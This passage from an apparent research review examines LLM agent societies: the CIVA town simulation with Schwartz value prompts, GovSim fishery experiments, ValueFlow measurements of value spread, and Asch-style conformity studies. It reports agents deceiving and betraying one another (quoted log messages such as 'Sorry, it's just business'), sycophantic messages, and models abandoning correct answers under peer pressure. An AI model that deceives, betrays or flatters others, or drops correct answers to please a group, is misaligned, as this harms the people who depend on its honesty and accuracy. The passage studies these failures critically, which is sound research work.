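The three factories in CIVA differ in capacity, but suppose for illustration that they are equal and that the residents spread out evenly. Each factory then has a capacity of 8.33 and an average of 8.33 workers. Its efficiency is about 0.67, so it produces 5.6 units and each worker gets 0.67, a third less than a day's needs. A resident who starts with eight units and only works will run out after about 24 days. If one factory absorbs the other two, keeps their full capacity and employs all 25 residents, efficiency rises to 0.997 and each worker gets almost exactly 1.0, so a merger can determine whether the town is able to feed everybody.

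Zhang and colleagues chose this curve so that enough residents would have to gather at a factory without overcrowding it. With their settings, however, each extra worker raises the factory's total output but always lowers each worker's share. Ten workers in the merged factory would get 1.9 units each, nearly twice what each of 25 workers would get. A resident's wage therefore rises whenever a co-worker dies, so a ruthless resident can gain both the victim's savings and a higher wage.

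The main measure of how the town fares, nAUP, is its average population relative to its starting population:

nAUP = (1/T) × (N₁/N₀ + N₂/N₀ + … + N_T/N₀)

Here N₀ is the starting population, N₁ is the population on day 1, and T is the number of days. A town that stays at 25 residents scores 1. A town that has 25 residents for ten days and five for the next 40 scores 0.36. A town scores above 1 if its population grows. The measure doesn't account for how well the residents live.

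### Strengthening or removing one value

To find out which values matter most, Zhang and colleagues gave every resident the same short value prompt. They used two prompts for each of Schwartz's ten values, one prizing it and one rejecting it, and ran three simulations with each prompt. They also ran the town with no value prompt. The table shows the five values with the clearest effects and GPT-4o's scores for them on the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which is scored from 1 to 6.

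| Value | No prompt | Prized | Rejected | What happened in the town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 5.48 | 5.93 | 1.21 | Prizing it kept the population stable; rejecting it led to rapid collapse |
| Security | 4.98 | 5.96 | 1.17 | Prizing it kept the population stable; rejecting it led to rapid collapse |
| Stimulation | 4.31 | 5.96 | 1.13 | Prizing it kept the population low |
| Tradition | 3.69 | 5.89 | 1.11 | Prizing it held back growth; rejecting it brought a brief boom before the population settled |
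| Power | 3.19 | 5.97 | 1.11 | Prizing it kept the population low; rejecting it had uneven effects |

The researchers call a value structurally critical if misalignment on it changes the community's long-term course, for example from stability to collapse. Changing conformity made almost no difference to the population, even though the prompts for it moved the questionnaire score about as far as the prompts for other values did.

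Questionnaire scores also poorly predicted how much a prompt would change behaviour. GPT-4o already scored so high on benevolence that the prompt could add less than half a point. But in a separate experiment with 15 residents, giving that prompt to all of them produced nearly twice the nAUP of giving it to 75%. A prompt that barely changes a model's questionnaire answers can still affect its behaviour when food is short, perhaps because it reminds the agent of a value it would otherwise neglect while struggling for cash.

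Zhang and colleagues describe the second type of prompt as removing a value, but its wording goes further. Residents "without" benevolence are told that they act "with indifference toward others' needs" and focus on their own advantage, and those "without" security are told that they embrace uncertainty and "even chaos". The researchers say that they excluded role-playing instructions, yet the template for every resident includes an instruction, partly in capital letters, to stay in character. The collapse therefore shows that GPT-4o will follow an instruction to be callous and that a callous population cannot last in this town. It doesn't show what would happen if a model cared a little less about benevolence.

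A further check raises doubts about whether each prompt changed only the value it named. Zhang and colleagues tested whether related values moved in the direction that Schwartz's circle predicts. Strengthening benevolence, for example, should lower power. The consistency scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.51, where 1 would mean that every related value moved as predicted. Only about half of the related values moved the right way, which is about what chance would produce, although the researchers call these scores high. The effect of a benevolence prompt may therefore come from its particular wording and not from benevolence as Schwartz defines it.

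### Value prevalence and tipping points

In practice, a community's agents would rarely all have the same prompt, so Zhang and colleagues varied value prevalence, the share of residents prompted to hold a given value. They tested benevolence, tradition and power at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%.

In the main part of their paper, the researchers report that the population changed abruptly when about 25% of residents rejected benevolence, or when about 75% prized power. They call these levels tipping points because a small increase in prevalence near them has a disproportionate effect. A plausible mechanism is that a few attackers leave enough cooperative residents alive to keep the factories going, while more attackers start a decline that the rest can't stop.

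The exact percentages deserve little weight. According to the appendix, the abrupt changes for benevolence and tradition occur at about 50%, and nAUP is already close to zero at 50% when residents prize power. The tested levels are also 25 points apart, so the experiment can't locate a threshold more precisely than that.

Each prevalence level also had only three runs, with 15 residents in each. Prevalence was the probability that a resident received the prompt. If the program drew each resident's prompt independently, a town at 25% would have about four such residents on average, but often as few as two or as many as six. A difference between two levels could therefore partly reflect chance variation in how many residents received the prompt. The computation required helps explain the small numbers, since the whole project took 312 simulations and about 1.3 billion tokens (the units of text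 that a model processes).

Tipping points also appear in research on social conventions, where a committed minority can persuade a population to switch conventions. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cites experiments that found this in groups of people and, more recently, in populations of LLM agents. It also cites work in which the necessary size of the minority depended on how people meet in groups. CIVA works differently because each resident keeps its value prompt for the whole run. Residents who reject benevolence can bring down the town without converting anyone, by attacking others and withholding help. But the tipping point in CIVA probably depends on circumstances too, so there is no reason to expect 25% to be a danger level for agent communities in general.

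### How close the town is to collapse

A town that looks stable may still be close to collapse. To measure this, Zhang and colleagues started towns with between 3 and 33 residents and estimated how the population tends to change at each size. An equilibrium is a size at which the expected change is zero. A town tends to return to a stable equilibrium after a small loss or gain, but to keep shrinking once it falls below an unstable one.

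For example, a town with a stable equilibrium at 25 residents and an unstable one at 6, the threshold for collapse, can lose up to 18 residents and still recover. If the threshold rises to 20, losing six residents is enough to start a collapse. When the two equilibria meet, the stable one disappears, and no population size is safe. Scientists who study complex systems such as ecosystems call this a fold bifurcation.

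The estimated distance between the equilibria was 19.0 without any value prompt. It fell to 5.4 when half the residents received a prompt that rejected benevolence, and to 11.2 when the prompt rejected power. It rose to 21.4 when the prompt rejected tradition.

The researchers looked for a second warning sign in the same simulations. A system near a tipping point usually recovers slowly from disturbances, so each day's population resembles the previous day's more closely. This day-to-day correlation was 0.985 at baseline, 0.993 without benevolence, 0.989 without power and 0.958 without tradition. The order is the same as for the distances, but this is not independent confirmation because both measures come from the same simulations. Zhang and colleagues present these methods as a way to describe a finite set of runs, not as a mathematical proof that the town has such equilibria.

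The result for benevolence is large and easy to interpret. The result for power is stranger, because prizing power kept the population low, but rejecting it brought the town closer to collapse. The researchers explain that residents who rejected power opposed hierarchy so strongly that they had little incentive to expand. They give the example of a resident who gives away cash in the name of equality while the town starves.

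The wording of the simulation may have contributed. The town needs mergers, but the prompt for funding one describes it as a "workplace conquest" between an attacker and a defender. A resident told to avoid domination could well refuse, even if the merger would feed everybody. If so, describing the merger as pooling resources might have changed the result.

### Why power and tradition look good on some measures

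Population size is only one way to judge a community. Zhang and colleagues also measured four aspects of what they call resilience, a term from research on how communities cope with disasters:

- Social capital compares cooperation with betrayal. The formula simplifies to C / (C + B), where C and B are the frequencies of cooperation and betrayal, so 0.9 means nine cooperative acts for each betrayal.
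- Economic development measures how equally cash is distributed, with 1 for perfect equality.
- Information and communication is the share of residents who belong to the largest group in which messages can pass, directly or through others, from anyone to anyone.
- Community competence is the average output per resident.

Prizing power lowered social capital from 0.9 to 0.7 and communication from 0.95 to 0.80, but it raised output per resident. This rise may come from deaths rather than from ambitious agents working harder. Under the wage formula, the same factory yields more per head when fewer people work in it, so a town where half the residents die will look more productive. Output fell slightly under benevolence, from 1.3 to 1.2, probably because more residents survived to share the wages. Benevolence improved the other three measures.

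Prizing tradition raised social capital from 0.9 to 1.0 and equality from 0.5 to 0.7, but kept the population down. According to the researchers, traditional residents kept to their existing networks and were slow to take in newcomers, whereas residents who rejected tradition formed new partnerships readily and raised new residents early on. Growing communities score higher on nAUP, so the traditional town scores badly. Someone who wanted a small, peaceful and fairly equal community could prefer tradition on the same figures. So when the researchers call tradition a risk to the system on the basis of nAUP, they are partly judging what a community is for.

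### Deception, betrayal and flattery

The researchers used GPT-5 as an LLM judge to read the logs in three-day portions and count seven kinds of behaviour between residents, including deception, betrayal, cooperation, power-seeking and sycophancy.

Power had the clearest associations. Prompting agents to value power correlated at 0.87 with both betrayal and deception, while prompting them to reject it correlated at −0.87 with betrayal and −0.97 with deception. These figures describe how consistently the behaviour accompanied the prompt, not how common it was. In one log, a resident who valued power asked a poorer neighbour to join a "guaranteed attack" on someone else, then attacked that neighbour with the message "Seizing control for our mutual benefit."

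Rejecting benevolence could have similar results. Resident 9 gave resident 12 a unit of cash to strengthen what it called their alliance. Later, when resident 12 was short of cash and had just thanked resident 9 for the alliance, resident 9 said "Sorry, it's just business" and attacked it.

Zhang and colleagues stress that such behaviour emerged without additional instructions. The shared prompts, however, said that more cash would make residents better at defeating others, gave "Join me to attack RX after wages" as an example of a message, and noted that the information residents pass on may be true or false. These instructions make it less surprising that deception occurred, but they can't explain why it was more common among residents who prized power, because every resident received them.

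Two results seem to go against common sense. Prizing power was also associated with more cooperation (0.67), and prizing benevolence with more sycophancy (0.79).

The first happens because the judge's instructions list joint attacks as an example of cooperation, so two residents who gang up on a third count as cooperating. Social capital uses the same labels, so a town of rival gangs could score higher than it should. Factory mergers raise the opposite problem, because the instructions list pushing for a merger to control wages as an example of power-seeking, although a merger may be the best way to keep everyone alive.

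The judge counted messages as sycophantic if they were excessively positive or submissive towards a powerful resident, apparently to gain favour, which is slightly different from flattering a chatbot's user. In the researchers' example, a benevolent resident with little cash decides to strengthen its bonds with several others and tells one of them, "Your strength inspires me." This could be flattery for protection, but a model told to nurture relationships might also phrase encouragement this way. Benevolent residents probably send more warm messages of every kind, and some of those will meet the definition of sycophancy. The association between benevolence and sycophancy is still a useful warning about benevolent reviewers in work teams.

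The researchers checked 30 of the three-day portions by hand and found no errors, but with a sample that small, the true error rate could still be nearly 10%. The check also tested only whether GPT-5 applied the definitions correctly, not whether the definitions were too broad. The researchers add that the judge and the agents may share biases, and they advise treating the counts as descriptions of interaction patterns, not as findings about what the agents intended.

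### Would the same values matter in another town?

CIVA is deliberately harsh. The factories' total capacity starts at one unit per resident, about what each needs, and they reach it only if the residents organise their work well. There are no courts, police or binding agreements. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that scarcity makes benevolence more important for survival, but argue that it can't explain the differences between values because the pressure was the same in every condition.

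That reply is correct for this town. But if scarcity makes benevolence matter more, the size of the effect depends on how scarce resources are, and the experiment never varied that. The test with a larger population kept scarcity constant too, with 100 residents sharing a maximum output of 100 units. Over three runs for each prompt, benevolence again supported growth and its rejection led to decline. This suggests that the result holds for larger towns, but the experiment didn't test towns with more resources per resident.

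Rules might matter as much as values. Lee and colleagues list rules and governance among four properties that a real society of agents should have, along with individual objectives, autonomy, and enough scale and complexity. They argue that researchers should turn these properties into adjustable settings. In CIVA, researchers could penalise failed attacks or let residents vote to exclude an attacker. If the town then survived without benevolence, its designers could protect it by improving either the residents' values or the rules.

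Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison of values and the prevalence experiment with a second backbone model, Mistral Medium (May 2025 version), and report similar patterns on a different scale. The direction of the main effects is therefore not unique to GPT-4o, but the researchers warn that the exact thresholds for collapse depend on the model. Both models are old by 2026 standards, and newer ones may respond differently to an instruction to be callous.

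### Sharing a lake

Other simulations test cooperation without assigning everyone a Schwartz value. The best-known is GovSim. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) uses it to give five agents a lake with up to 100 tons of fish. Every month the agents privately decide how much to catch, learn what the others caught, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If the group catches no more than 50 tons from a full lake, the lake is full again the next month. If fewer than five tons remain, the fishery collapses. In two parallel versions, the agents share a pasture or a river.

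The instructions were meant to favour neither greed nor cooperation. GPT-4o, the best of 15 models, kept the resource going for all 12 months in eight of 15 runs (53.3%). Claude 3 Opus did so in 46.7%, and most of the smaller models used it up in the first month. These results are for 2024 models and don't describe current systems.

The models that survived longest were also the best at calculating a sustainable catch from the lake. A model's accuracy at working out this limit while estimating what others would take accounted for 82% of the variation in survival time between models. The weaker models may therefore have emptied the lake because they failed to foresee the effects of their catch, rather than because they had worse values.

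Piatti and colleagues also tried a prompt based on universalisation, the moral test of asking what would happen if everybody did the same. It extended survival by an average of four months. However, the prompt also stated the most that each agent could take before the stock would shrink, so the improvement may have come from that figure, the moral test or both.

A closer parallel to CIVA is the experiment in which a newcomer who cared only about its own profit joined four agents who had already fished together for three months. With GPT-4o, the community survived in five of 15 runs, down from eight, and the catch became much less equal. In one run, the others persuaded the newcomer to take less. Talking helped in general, as agents overused the resource by 22% more without it, so the effect of one selfish agent depended on whether the others could respond to it.

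*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) extended GovSim by giving leaders different values. These values were based on social value orientation, a psychological measure of how much people care about their own gain compared with other people's. A competitive leader wants to do better than the group, an individualistic one maximises its own gain, a prosocial one aims for the good of the group, and an altruistic one accepts a personal loss to help the group. The other agents had neutral personas. Each leader proposed a policy, but every agent still chose its own catch in private.

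The table gives the results for groups of eight GPT-4o agents instructed to be truthful, with ten runs for each type of group. A run survives if it lasts all six rounds.

| Leader | Runs that survived | Total harvest of the group | Leader's own harvest per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 118 | – |
| Competitive | 0% | 101 | 34.7 |
| Individualistic | 40% | 165 | 9.1 |
| Prosocial | 90% | 221 | 4.9 |
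| Altruistic | 80% | 182 | 3.0 |
| Elected from mixed candidates | 63% | 179 | – |

A leader's values clearly mattered, even though only one agent in eight had them. Some of this effect came directly from how much the leader itself took. With an average rate of regrowth, the whole group could sustainably take 50 units from a full stock, and the competitive leader alone took almost 35. The collapse of its group is therefore weak evidence that it influenced the other agents.

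Prosocial leaders also did better than altruistic ones, whose groups harvested less in total. The altruists took only three units a round when 6.25 would have been sustainable. Caring more about others did not always produce more for the group, because leaving extra fish in a full lake did not add to the harvest.

Faulkner and colleagues report that elections increased total harvests by 55.4% compared with groups that had no leader, and by 16.7% compared with groups that had a fixed leader. The 16.7% figure averages over all the fixed leaders, including the disastrous competitive ones. In the paper's table, a permanent prosocial leader did better than the elected leaders on average. Elections help by keeping a group from being stuck with a bad leader, and voters tended to prefer prosocial and altruistic candidates.

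The effect of the candidate list differed between experiments. With GPT-4o, groups choosing from a competitive-leaning list survived in half of the runs when told to be truthful, but in only one of ten when the instructions permitted deception. In groups of 20 GPT-4.1 agents with truthful instructions, the same kind of list produced the highest harvest of all, and every run survived. Both the model and the group size changed, so we can't tell which of them made the difference.

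These variations support the advice in *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) to specify the environment in which agents interact and not to treat cooperation as a stable property of a model. They also make it useful to compare agents with people, since a task may be hard for both. In *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025), groups of people usually finished a shared harvesting game with apples left, while LLM groups tended to use up all the apples before 250 steps. People also did well in a version that was four times as long and had slower apple regrowth, so the original task was clearly within human ability.

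### Deception without a value prompt

Agents in a competitive setting may deceive one another even if nobody has told them to value power. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), agents managed industrial, military and ecological resources and could attack their neighbours. The experimenters falsely told them that common resources could regenerate. Some agents deceived others without permission to lie. Explicit permission increased bluffs and diversions more than it increased direct betrayal.

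In that game, agents attacked more often when they could see how their neighbours were doing, but more of the natural environment survived and the agents coexisted better. Announcing future attacks reduced the risk of extinction without reducing conflict. Counting attacks or lies would therefore have been a poor measure of how likely the community was to survive.

*Evolving Deception* (2026) studied agents that revised their strategies over repeated rounds of a bidding game. Under competitive pressure, the agents gradually became more deceptive without being prompted to, and they produced justifications for their deception. Honest strategies became a disadvantage. The experiment relied on LLMs to audit the agents' behaviour, so it shares one of CIVA's weaknesses. The bidding game also leaves out most of the long-term effects of reputation that might make honesty advantageous.

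Both experiments suggest that the deception in CIVA came from the competition for cash and the prompt to prize power. CIVA can show the effect of the prompt because residents with different values faced the same competition. To measure the effect of competition, researchers would have to run the town again with plenty of food and count how often residents who prize power still lie when they have little to gain.

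## Experiments that trace how values spread between agents

Residents who rejected benevolence could ruin CIVA's town without changing anyone else's values, but values may also spread from one agent to another. If the drafter in the budget team is told to prize wealth above everything else, the final version might favour wealth too, even though the writer has no such instruction. Liu and colleagues built ValueFlow to measure how much of a value passes between agents.

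### How ValueFlow works

ValueFlow treats a team as a directed graph, a set of points (nodes) with arrows between them. Each node is one reply from one agent, and an arrow shows that the author of the later reply had read the earlier one. The budget team has three nodes, with arrows from the drafter to the reviewer and from both to the writer. If the drafter revises the draft, the revision is a new node, so the arrows never form a loop.

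Each run covers one of the 56 values. Every agent answers the ten questions about that value, seven in favour of it and three against, using at most 50 words per answer. Agents further along the graph see earlier agents' answers before giving their own, and the LLM judge scores every answer.

The experimenters then shift the value at a chosen point and compare the scores with those from an undisturbed run. To do this, they instruct extra agents to endorse or reject the value as strongly as possible, and add those agents' answers to what the chosen agent reads. The extra agents oppose the chosen agent's starting tendency, endorsing the value if that agent scores below 6 and rejecting it otherwise. Ordinary teammates would rarely push so hard, and Liu and colleagues describe the method as a stress test.

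The judge agreed well with two people who scored 224 of the same answers. Its scores had a correlation of 0.83 with theirs and differed by 0.8 points on average. This agreement is better than in the survey-based simulation, probably because a short answer to a yes-or-no question is easier to interpret than a conversation. The questions are less reliable. People read 168 of them and decided whether answering "yes" would favour the value, and the majority agreed with the intended direction for 87%. About one question in eight may therefore count in the wrong direction.

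### How far one agent moves

To study a single agent, the experimenters show it five other replies and vary how strongly these lean for or against the value. They then fit a straight line to the results:

y = βx + c

Here x is the average score of the five replies, y is the agent's own score, and c is a constant. The slope β is the agent's susceptibility. If β is 0.5, a fall of four points in the others' average lowers the agent's score by two points. An agent with a β of 0 ignores the others, and one with a β of 1 changes its score by as much as their average changes. The equation resembles a classic model of opinion by the statistician Morris DeGroot, in which people repeatedly move to a weighted average of one another's opinions. ValueFlow estimates the weight from behaviour instead of fixing it in advance.

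The table gives each model's average β over all 56 values.

| Backbone model | Mean β |
|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 0.605 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.562 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.452 |
| GPT-4o | 0.408 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.325 |

All five models are old, so the figures don't describe current systems. The figures also depend on the instructions. The standard prompt instructs the agent to examine the other replies and then give an updated answer, which encourages it to change its answer. This may help explain why these agents changed so much more than those in the survey-based simulation, whose instructions described values as slow to change.

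β varied more between values than between models. In Qwen3-8B, it was 1.05 for preserving one's public image and 0.99 for detachment from worldly concerns, but below 0.3 for some other values. When Liu and colleagues grouped the 56 values into Schwartz's ten, stimulation (0.70) and tradition (0.68) moved most, while benevolence (0.47), universalism (0.42) and hedonism (0.42) moved least.

The researchers suggest that widely shared values resist pressure from peers. This fits benevolence, but social power also had a low β, even though hardly any model recommends controlling other people. A simpler explanation is that models move least where training has given them a firm answer, whether for or against. The ranking is also only moderately stable. When the researchers wrote five new questions for each value, the new ranking had a correlation of 0.60 with the old one.

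An open-minded persona usually raised β, though the size of the increase varied widely between values. The persona tells the agent to give others' views a lot of weight and to side with a coherent majority, so some increase was almost guaranteed. It is more informative that β hardly changed for a few values.

Agents also moved further when the five replies came from personas with different countries and fields of expertise than when all five shared one background, even when the average score was similar. Agreement among independent witnesses deserves more weight, but the five personas all ran on the same backbone model, so their agreement was less independent than it looked. Adding varied personas to a team to guard against a shared bias could therefore make that bias more convincing.

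Agents might also be responding to their peers' confidence rather than to values. Liu and colleagues tested this on ten values, using peers who sounded very sure of themselves but had no instruction about the value. The target agent's scores varied over a range of 1.9 points, compared with 6.1 points when the peers promoted or rejected the value, so confident wording alone could account for about a third of the movement.

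### From one agent to the whole network

System susceptibility (SS) measures how far a shift at one point changes the final outputs:

SS = (|p₁ − b₁| + |p₂ − b₂| + … + |pₘ − bₘ|) / (m × Δ)

Here m is the number of agents that produce final outputs, b is each such agent's score in the undisturbed run, p is its score after the shift, and Δ is the size of the shift. If the experimenters shift one agent by eight points and two final agents move by one and three points, the average movement is two points, so SS is 2/8, or 0.25. The formula ignores the direction of each change, so random variation raises the score instead of cancelling out.

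Agent susceptibility gives a rough prediction for the whole system. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues arranged agents in layers of five, where each agent read all the replies from the layer before. They shifted every agent in the first layer and left the others alone. If each later layer passed on a fraction β of the shift it received, β × β × β would remain after three more layers:

| β of the value | Share left after three layers |
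|---|---|
| 0.98 | 94% |
| 0.59 | 21% |
| 0.28 | 2% |

The measured decay followed this order. The shift in the value with a β of 0.98 persisted through the layers, while the shift in the value with a β of 0.28 faded quickly, some of it in the first round. This doesn't confirm the percentages, because it covers only one value at each level and Liu and colleagues present it as a qualitative illustration. They also compared β, estimated from the new questions, with SS for six values. The rank correlation was 0.54, which could easily arise by chance with so few values (p = 0.27). This evidence is too weak to support their statement that β "strongly predicts" what happens in the system.

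The researchers also shifted the values of single agents in six kinds of network, including a chain, a tree, a star with a central hub, and a mesh with many connections. The final outputs moved by 11% (in the tree) to 21% (in the mesh) of the shift measured at the agent itself. These figures can't be used to rank the designs, because the networks had between 4 and 11 nodes and SS averages over different numbers of outputs.

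Comparisons within one network are more reliable. A shift had more effect if it started at a central agent or at one whose replies reached more of the final outputs. It had less effect if the shifted agent also read many undisturbed replies, which diluted the extreme ones. In the budget team, a strange value is therefore riskier in the drafter than in the reviewer, because everyone else reads the draft.

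An average can hide a badly affected agent. Across 60 combinations of value, network and position, the final agent that moved furthest had a score about 2.4 times the average, and in a quarter of cases it moved by more than 30% of the shift. If a support service runs several agents and only one talks to users about medication, the average is little help in judging whether that agent is safe.

*Contagion Networks* (2026) treats influence the same way as *ValueFlow*. It follows the strategies that evaluator agents prefer, which can also spread or fade depending on the shape of the network and the mix of evaluators.

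### Where the straight line fails

The layered example assumes that agents respond in proportion to what they read. This is a fair approximation within one agent, since a straight line explained about three-quarters of the variation for a typical value in Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o. It is less convincing over the full range of shifts, because when the researchers estimated β separately from weak and strong shifts, the two rankings of values had a correlation of only 0.55.

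A slope above 1, such as the 1.05 for public image, would mean that each layer enlarges the shift. The shift can't keep growing for long on a scale that ends at 10. The estimate's 95% interval also runs from 0.73 to 1.44, so it isn't good evidence that agents amplify one another's values.

Networks were much harder to predict. Liu and colleagues tried a simple formula:

predicted SS = β × R / (1 + k)

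Here R is the share of final agents that the shifted agent's reply can reach, and k is the number of agents whose replies the shifted agent reads. Over 144 combinations, the formula explained only 12% of the variation in SS. Its predictions correlated fairly well with SS for the mesh (0.67) but weakly and negatively for the star (−0.23), where everything passes through the hub.

A more realistic task produced the clearest departure. A planner wrote an outline for an opinion piece, a drafter turned it into three paragraphs, and a reviser polished the text. All three agents ran on Qwen3-8B. In half of the 36 runs, the planner had instructions to hold one value strongly, either detachment or national security, and to let it shape the argument. The other two agents were not told about this. Another model rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how strongly each text endorsed the value.

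National security scored 4 at every stage without the instruction and 7 at every stage with it. Its β is 0.81, so a proportional response would have left about 66% of the three-point rise after two steps, but the full rise remained. For detachment, the rise shrank from 4 points to 3.9, almost exactly as its β of 0.99 predicts. Of the two values, only national security clearly departs from a proportional response. Even there, an outline could lose some of its emphasis without its rating falling, because the scale stops at 7.

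The result is still a practical warning, because an agent in a work team may pass on another agent's values just by doing its task, without being persuaded of them. A drafter's job is to write what the outline says, and it would be doing that job badly if it quietly removed the planner's argument.

### Updating or just giving in?

Questions about values rarely have a correct answer, so ValueFlow can't show whether an agent changed its view for a good reason. Experiments with factual questions can, and many of them adapt a study by the psychologist Solomon Asch in which people had to say which of three lines matched another in length. The answer was obvious, but when the others in the room, who were actors, all gave the same wrong answer, participants went along with them about a third of the time.

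People may follow a group because they take its opinion as evidence (informational influence) or because they want to fit in (normative influence). *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) used separate tasks to test for each, and up to five of the six models showed both. For a model, "normative" describes behaviour in a situation that rewards acceptance or avoiding conflict, and doesn't mean that the model wants to be liked.

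Current models conform too. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) tested GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, and Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model filled the gap in a sentence 100 times, which showed how often it wrote each word. It then chose between words in a multiple-choice question, first alone and then after reading that up to ten other participants had all picked the word it chose less often.

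With ten participants, the share of trials in which a model chose their word rose by 49 percentage points if the model had written that word at least five times on its own. For a word it had never written, the rise was 30 points if the meaning was close to that of the model's favourite word and zero if it was far from it. For plausible words, the shift grew as the group increased from one to five participants, then changed by less than three points between five and ten.

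Switching between two words that both fit the sentence is hardly a mistake, so these figures mostly show how consensus can settle an open choice. Many questions about values are also open, such as whether a budget should put security before novelty, so an agent might follow its colleagues more readily on values than on arithmetic. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest, but didn't test, that a series of small, plausible steps could lead a model to an answer it would reject if it saw that answer at the start.

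Models also give up correct answers. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 open-weight models a wrong answer that seven peers all gave. The models adopted it in 13.3% of trials, well below the human rate in Asch's study. When the researchers assigned a model to "Group Blue", it followed a wrong majority from its own group in 16.4% of trials and one from "Group Green" in 4.2%. The labels carried no information about who was right, so the difference can't come from sensible use of evidence.

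In Asch's experiments with people, a single ally who gave the correct answer reduced conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. An ally from the majority's group had no such effect on the models. When the majority belonged to the model's group but the ally did not, the model adopted the wrong answer more often than with no ally (21.4% against 16.7%, averaged over three kinds of group). So a team can't rely on one dissenting agent to correct the rest.

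### Do peers mislead more than they help?

An agent that never changed its mind would resist every bad argument, but it would also be useless in a team. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, therefore counted changes from right answers to wrong ones as well as from wrong to right. Four small models from 2024 answered a question, saw the answers of six simulated peers without any reasons, and answered again. In one version, used for comparison, three peers gave the correct answer and three gave different wrong ones.

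| Peers' answers | Correct answers that became wrong | Wrong answers that became correct |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 15.6% | 32.7% |
| All wrong | 62.9% | – |
| All correct | – | 51.5% |

Agreement on a wrong answer raised harmful changes by 47 points, while agreement on a correct answer raised useful changes by 19. Qu and colleagues conclude that models are easier to mislead than to correct. They point out that a bare answer may be enough to make a model doubt its own answer without helping it solve the problem, and that the questions a model first got wrong were probably harder.

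The choice of comparison also widens the gap. With mixed peers, the correct answer had three votes and no other answer had more than one, so the setup itself encouraged useful changes and discouraged harmful ones. The final rates of 62.9% and 51.5% are much closer together. Qwen2.5-7B seems to have followed the group whether it was right or wrong. It gave up 95.5% of its correct answers when all the peers were wrong and 98.2% of its wrong answers when all were right.

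*LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (Song, Pala and colleagues, 2025) measures the trade-off using utility and resistance. Utility is the share of a model's original errors that it corrects after seeing its peers' answers. Resistance is the share of its originally correct answers that it keeps. An agent that gets 80 of 100 questions right by itself, with a resistance of 0.9 and a utility of 0.3, would lose eight correct answers and gain six, so the team would make it slightly less accurate. A good agent has more correct answers to lose than errors to fix, so it needs high resistance to avoid becoming less accurate.

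Song and colleagues report that models typically lost more correct answers than they gained. The study's design contributed to this, because each simulated peer was equally likely to repeat the model's answer, give a plausible wrong alternative, or give an alternative that was easier to judge. Two of these three options opposed the model when it was right, but only one gave the correct answer when it was wrong, so the model had fewer chances to improve than to get worse.

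Agents may do better or worse in real teams than in these tests. *CONCAT* (2026) criticises conformity experiments for relying on unanimous or carefully controlled peers, when agents in practice usually give a mixture of answers with varying confidence. Peers who explained their reasons might also help more than peers who only voted, though a convincing explanation can also support a wrong answer.

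### Which safeguards have researchers tested?

Liu and colleagues propose keeping highly susceptible models out of central positions and positions next to the final output. In theory, this could help a lot. Using each model's average β, agents running on Gemma3-27B would pass on 22% of a shift over three steps, while agents running on Llama-3.3-70B would pass on only 3%.

The researchers did not test the proposal. Every agent in their network experiments ran on Qwen3-8B, and they leave mixed teams to future work. Even when the average β is low, β can be high for the one value that matters in a particular job. The safeguard also can't stop a value that comes from an agent's own instructions, as in the writing experiment, because β measures only the response to peers.

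They also recommend letting sensitive agents read more replies, which the results from their own networks partly support. This works if the extra replies come from agents that have not shifted. In the layered experiment, each agent read five replies, but all five came from agents that had already shifted, and the value with a β of 0.98 kept spreading. Similarly, three reviewers who have all read the same biased draft may offer little protection against its bias.

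A further suggestion is to compare a system's measured SS with the value predicted by the simple formula above and treat a large difference as a warning. Since the formula explains only 12% of the variation, this test would probably flag many ordinary systems.

Researchers have done more to test safeguards against wrong factual answers. Soffer and colleagues found that asking models for step-by-step reasoning reduced conformity from 13.3% to 6.7%, and that most of the differences between groups became too small to detect. Qu and colleagues found that reasoning reduced harmful changes of answer only when all the peers were wrong. Asking models to reflect once more on their answer made them less likely to change it at all, so they also missed some useful corrections.

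Training has mixed results too. Song and colleagues compared special prompts, fine-tuning on correct answers, and reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers in simulated teams. Reinforcement learning gave the best accuracy overall, but the trained models lost more of their accuracy under social influence than the original models, a weakness that final accuracy alone doesn't show.

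It is hard to block only the harmful changes. Hu explains in *One Axis, No Brake* that a change is harmful exactly when the model's first answer was right, so a filter would have to detect whether that answer was right. A model that could detect this reliably would have less need of its peers.

Soffer and colleagues recommend that agents answer independently before they see one another's work, and that systems weigh the evidence for an answer more heavily than its author's credentials. Evidence should count for more because labels are easy to fake. A wrong majority described as "safety-aligned" persuaded the models in 19.6% of trials, compared with 6.2% for one described as not safety-aligned. Asking for an early answer isn't enough, because the models that Qu and colleagues tested gave up their first answer even though it was still in the conversation. The system has to store the independent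 answers and use them in the final decision.

Checking values takes a further step because there is no answer key. The operator of a budget team would first have to decide how much weight the final version should give to, say, security and novelty, and then compare the text with that decision. The system that detects and repairs mismatches between a model's stated values and its advice could be a starting point, but its developers tested it on single replies to people asking for advice, not on a chain of agents that build on one another's work.

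## How shared values affect trust between agents

Soffer and colleagues found that models follow a wrong majority more readily when it belongs to their own group. Shared values might have a similar effect. In a team of agents preparing a budget, a reviewer that shares the drafter's values may check the draft less carefully.

People with similar values tend to trust each other and have close relationships. *Value-Based Large Language Model Agent Simulation for Mutual Evaluation of Trust* (Sakamoto, Uchida and Ishiguro, 2025) tests whether this is also true of LLM agents.

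### Which models followed the value prompts?

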